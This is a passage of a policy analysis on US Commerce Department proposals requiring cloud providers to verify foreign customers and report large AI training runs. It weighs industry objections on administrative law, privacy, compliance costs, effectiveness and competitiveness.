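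The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a procedural objection that applies only to AI reporting. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must invite public comment on a rule that creates legal obligations, but not on one that interprets an existing rule. The coalition argued that the technical conditions in BIS's planned "interpretive rules" would determine who had to report, and that an agency cannot avoid public comment by writing a vague rule and "interpreting" it later.

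This is a good argument, and BIS's own wording supports it. In the preamble, BIS calls the future determination "a binding interpretation", and binding legal effect is one of the main signs that a rule needs public comment. One of the cases the coalition cited, *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), is especially similar. The department required owners of dangerous animals to have eight-foot fences, based on a regulation that said only that enclosures must be sound. The court held that the department could not derive a specific number from such general language without public comment. A threshold of 10^26 operations would be just as hard to derive from "technical parameters of concern". BIS could easily have avoided this problem by publishing the conditions in draft and taking comments.

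Most of the privacy-law objections concerned the CIP. CCIA pointed to privacy laws in sixteen US states and to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought keeping every foreign customer's details for two years after an account closed conflicted with the GDPR. BSA wanted to limit retention to 90 days.

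AI reporting raises a smaller version of the problem because the GDPR protects people, not companies. It does not cover a firm's training methods, but it could cover the names of the firm's owners and some of the contact details and IP addresses in a report. SIIA was more concerned about the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The European Court of Justice had struck down its predecessor in 2020 because US law did not protect the data well enough. SIIA warned that an AI reporting duty that bypassed the SCA's limits on government access would give critics of the new agreement another argument against it.

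The Bureau of Industry and Security had answered earlier comments on privacy law in one sentence. It wrote that it had sought to make the rules consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption applied. It did not name the exemptions. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so a provider reporting to Commerce would have needed another legal ground.

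## Compliance cost, effectiveness and competitiveness

Cloud companies also argued that the proposed rule would be expensive, would stop few hackers and would send customers to foreign competitors. They aimed these arguments mainly at the CIP, and only some apply to AI reporting.

### Where the costs arise

Providers would have to check every customer to find the foreign ones. BSA therefore expected them to search for the owners of all customers, including small firms and listed companies, and to have staff read documents in different languages. ITIF also expected manual checks, because few customers have electronic identity documents, and thought the resulting delays would deter foreign customers. BSA asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts during the checks.

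The proposed rule was somewhat more flexible than these filings suggest. It allowed providers to verify identities without documents and to adjust their checks to the risk. A company that only resold another provider's services could adopt that provider's customer identification program. But providers still had to identify anyone who controlled a potential customer or owned at least 25% of it.

BSA thought most annual certifications would contain nothing new and that Commerce would need many more staff to read them. It wanted providers to file only after a significant change. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the government's cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, with two employees each spending ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to about $1.02 million.

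Providers would also have had to police their foreign resellers and close the account of any that failed to make good-faith efforts against misuse. BSA replied that a provider cannot see into a reseller's systems. It also objected to keeping records for two years and proposed 90 days instead. It was concerned less about storage costs than about theft, since a store of customers' identity details attracts hackers.

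Voci expected providers to need new compliance teams, like those at banks, and asked Commerce to scale any CIP to the size of the provider. CCIA warned that providers would stop offering free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. The warning is plausible because BIS itself estimated that each identity check would cost $39, and a customer on a free plan pays nothing.

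### The Department's estimates

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies it would cover. The low estimate assumed 25 providers. The high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought the rule would not affect most of them.

The table shows annual costs, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate. BIS's lowest total, $270,672, is based on a 3% rate.

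| Task | Assumed work per firm | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12 hours, once | $3,004 | $0.4 million |
| Writing a CIP | 80 hours, once | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new accounts | 100–1,000 a year, 20 minutes each | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | 1–3 times a year, 36–104 hours each | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certification | 13–29 hours | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
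| Educating foreign resellers | 130 hours, once | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Reseller paperwork and AI reports | 28–80 hours a year | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| **Total** | | **$276,633** | **$171.7 million** |

BIS priced only staff time, at $118 an hour for managers and $157 for lawyers, and left out software and lost sales. Its high estimate probably includes far too many companies and far too few accounts at the largest ones. BIS described the market as dominated by four providers, yet it assumed that no firm would check more than 1,000 new accounts a year. A provider that checked a million accounts at 20 minutes each would spend about $39 million, more than half of what BIS allowed for all 1,837 firms, though automated checks would cost less.

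The high estimate averages about $93,000 a year per firm, or roughly 800 hours of a manager's time. That would be a negligible expense for Amazon but might be a noticeable one for a small hosting company, so BIS's own figures give some support to the Chamber's concern about small providers.

BSA, the Chamber, CCIA, ITIF and the US-China Business Council complained about compliance costs without giving a figure. Another of the 522 submissions may contain one.

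### What AI reporting would cost

BIS did not estimate the cost of AI reporting separately. It combined the reports with paperwork from foreign resellers, and together they make up about 9% of either total. BIS based this estimate on the share of providers that have foreign resellers, so the number of training runs does not affect it.

BIS estimated that an AI report would take 20 minutes on average, the same as an identity check. That estimate is far too low for a certified report that had to cover four years of a customer's security incidents.

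BIS's September 2024 proposal suggests that the 20-minute figure was far too low. The proposal would have required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report directly to BIS every quarter. BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours per company and 83 hours per report. That is 250 times as long as 20 minutes, although the two reports would have covered different things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and CCIA both told BIS that even 333 hours was too low.

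Still, 83 hours would cost only $10,000 to $13,000 at BIS's hourly rates. Renting the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Paperwork costs are therefore a weak objection to reporting the largest training runs. Providers would probably have spent more working out which other purchases "could result" in training, but none of these five groups estimated that cost.

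### Whether identity checks would stop hackers

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the president, had already studied foreign hackers' use of American infrastructure. The working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that the identity checks in Order 13984 were unlikely to reduce that use.

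Experts told NSTAC that the most dangerous attackers are also the best at evading identity checks. They can pose as Americans, using US addresses, phone numbers and internet connections, or break into someone else's account. CCIA and ITIF gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hijacked routers and used valid login details. It kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. Hackers who work this way may never need to open a cloud account. NSTAC also warned that the checks could expand the market for stolen identities.

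The Chamber, BSA, CCIA and ITIF cited NSTAC in their filings, but it was not independent. Executives from Amazon and Broadcom chaired the subcommittee behind the report, and its members included staff from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and ITI. NSTAC also acknowledged that it had seen no rigorous study of the trade-offs in trying to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. It based its conclusion on the opinions of experts, who disagreed. Some government officials thought the checks would improve threat monitoring, while another said there was no data on whether they would help.

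Some of NSTAC's evidence favours identity checks. Law enforcement officials told it that criminals seek out resellers who ask for little identification, which suggests that the checks hinder them. NSTAC also criticised the planned rules for not clearly covering resellers' customers, but Biden's order extended the checks to those customers about a month after the date CCIA gives for the final report. The CIP was partly meant to give investigators records after an attack, and a hacker's payment details and IP addresses might help even when the name is false.

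None of this shows whether AI reporting would work. NSTAC finished its work before Biden's order created the reporting duty, and did not consider it. Someone who needs tens of thousands of chips could hardly get them with a stolen credit card, but might get them through a front company.

A more serious problem is that hackers do not need to train a model. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted in comments to BIS that criminals had recently used Llama 2, an existing model that anyone could download. Reports on training would not have revealed this use. ITIF added that a developer could avoid reporting by staying just below a compute threshold.

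### A stronger ADP, or identity checks first

NSTAC described the kind of measures that the ADP, the trade groups' preferred remedy, might include. Providers can block the network port commonly used for spam, cut connections to servers known to control malware, watch for unusual behaviour and suspend suspicious accounts. These measures work the same way whether the attacker is foreign or American.

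Filers complained that the proposed exemption was too uncertain to justify investing in an ADP. BIS set no deadline for a decision and could revoke an exemption at any time. CCIA predicted that many companies would therefore choose a CIP, even though it considered CIPs ineffective. BSA wanted providers with recognised cybersecurity certifications to qualify without applying. The Chamber asked for written reasons, a right of appeal and at least two years to set up a CIP after a decision.

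The Institute for Security and Technology, which is not a trade group, also supported the ADP in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), provided that Commerce specified what an ADP must contain at a minimum, gave companies time to build one and added safeguards against arbitrary revocation.

The case for the Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) also lacks measurements. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) found that skilled attackers still get past defences of this kind and that small providers often cannot afford them. The ADP could therefore leave small providers with the same cost problem as the Customer Identification Program (CIP). It also would not replace AI reporting, because it is meant to deter misuse, and training a model is not misuse.

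Feldgoise and Dohmen disagreed with the trade groups about what should come first. They called identity checks "an important and appropriate first step" but accepted that the checks would not stop every attacker. They wanted AI reporting to wait until BIS had explained its purpose and persuaded allies to adopt similar rules.

They argued that BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use, although much of the harm depends on how people use them. A model may also acquire dangerous capabilities late in its development, or show them only after extensive testing. They suggested that BIS consider looking for dangerous uses on cloud platforms instead, if technically possible.

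That would catch someone using a downloaded model, but it would be more intrusive than training reports, which could also give the government earlier warning. Feldgoise and Dohmen were right that BIS should have made that case itself, since it was asking companies and allies to accept the cost.

### Whether customers would leave

Friedman reported from the AWS filing that the company feared customers would leave for foreign clouds. BSA, the Chamber and the US-China Business Council shared that fear. Their argument depends on several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

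Foreign distrust of US government access is well documented. European regulators questioned the use of American clouds after the 2020 court ruling on data transfers. European officials have also objected to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires American providers to produce data stored abroad in response to a valid legal demand. ITIF feared that the new duty would become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting". The duty went further than that law by requiring routine reports without a legal demand in each case, but the reports would have contained descriptions of customers and their training runs, not their stored data.

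There is much less evidence that customers would leave. One company told NSTAC that another government's identity rules had significantly affected its business in that country because customers did not want to give the extra information. NSTAC did not name the company or the country and gave no figures. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who had no cloud business to protect, agreed that AI reporting could push developers towards foreign providers.

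A customer with a small website can switch providers more easily than one that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips. A developer might not have had to leave its American supplier, since it could perhaps have signed with one of that supplier's foreign subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover. The corporate group would then have kept the revenue, but the Commerce Department would not have received a report.

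The US-China Business Council expected Huawei and Alibaba to gain, especially in emerging markets, where it thought customers worried less about foreign data collection. Voci said Chinese providers sell below cost in those markets to win customers. Neither gave market shares or examples of lost contracts.

The council's argument also has a weakness, because customers who care little about foreign data collection have little reason to leave an American cloud over its reports to Washington. Higher prices or slow identity checks might still put them off. Chinese clouds were also at a disadvantage for large training runs because US export controls limited their access to the best chips.

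Filers also warned that Europe would respond with rules that exclude American providers. Voci cited France's SecNumCloud security label and drafts of an EU cloud certification scheme, some of which required foreign companies to keep and process data in the EU. Both began before the proposed rule. But ITIF argued that France was already using fears about the CLOUD Act to justify such restrictions, and a new US reporting law could have strengthened the case for them. None of these filers estimated how much business American providers would lose.

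### Limiting reports to countries of concern

The Chamber asked Commerce to limit AI reporting to customers based in "specific countries of concern". The eleven associations suggested the same limit in the *IaaS Multi Association Letter*, to avoid damaging relations with allies. Neither the Chamber nor the associations listed the countries.

Limiting the reporting duty to customers in listed countries would have removed most of the friction with Europe, and the German university in SIIA's example would not have had to answer questions about its models. But developers in the listed countries would have had a reason to rent through a company elsewhere. To prevent that, Commerce would have had to consider where a customer's owners were based as well as the customer's own address. Tracing owners is expensive across millions of accounts but manageable for the few customers who can afford a frontier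 training run.

The limit might also have required changing Biden's order, which called for reports on any "foreign person". And the government would have learned nothing about powerful models that developers in other countries trained on American clouds.

### Later proposals

The September 2024 proposal covered American companies' own models and computing clusters above certain thresholds, including those they planned to develop within six months. The trade groups' response to it therefore helps show whether they opposed AI reporting itself or only reporting by cloud providers.

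Neither CCIA nor the Chamber opposed the basic idea of reporting. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and 60 days rather than 30 to answer follow-up questions. The Chamber wanted annual reports. Both asked BIS to keep the reports secure and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

In April the Chamber argued that the cloud reporting duty had legal, technical and policy defects, so its milder response in October suggests that it objected mainly to providers reporting on their customers. BSA's April proposal that foreign customers notify the government themselves suggests that it had the same objection. Direct reporting was also easier for the groups to accept because BIS expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. But it would not have replaced the cloud duty, since it did not cover foreign developers using American clouds from abroad. The direct reporting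 proposal lost its basis when Trump revoked Order 14110.

Trade groups made the competitiveness argument again in December 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing limits on AI chip exports. CCIA, ITI, SIIA and two other associations warned the White House in a letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (SIIA, 2024), that country-by-country caps would alienate partners and drive buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The argument is stronger against caps than against cloud reporting, because a buyer that has reached its cap must find another supplier or do without, while a customer whose provider files a report can still rent the chips.

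The associations also doubted that BIS had enough staff to run a worldwide licensing system and complained that it had not consulted them properly. BIS issued the limits in January 2025 as the AI diffusion rule. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The associations' prediction about the caps was therefore never tested.

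In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring the remote use of controlled chips under export-control law. Searches found no statement on the bill from AWS, Microsoft, BSA, CCIA or the Chamber.
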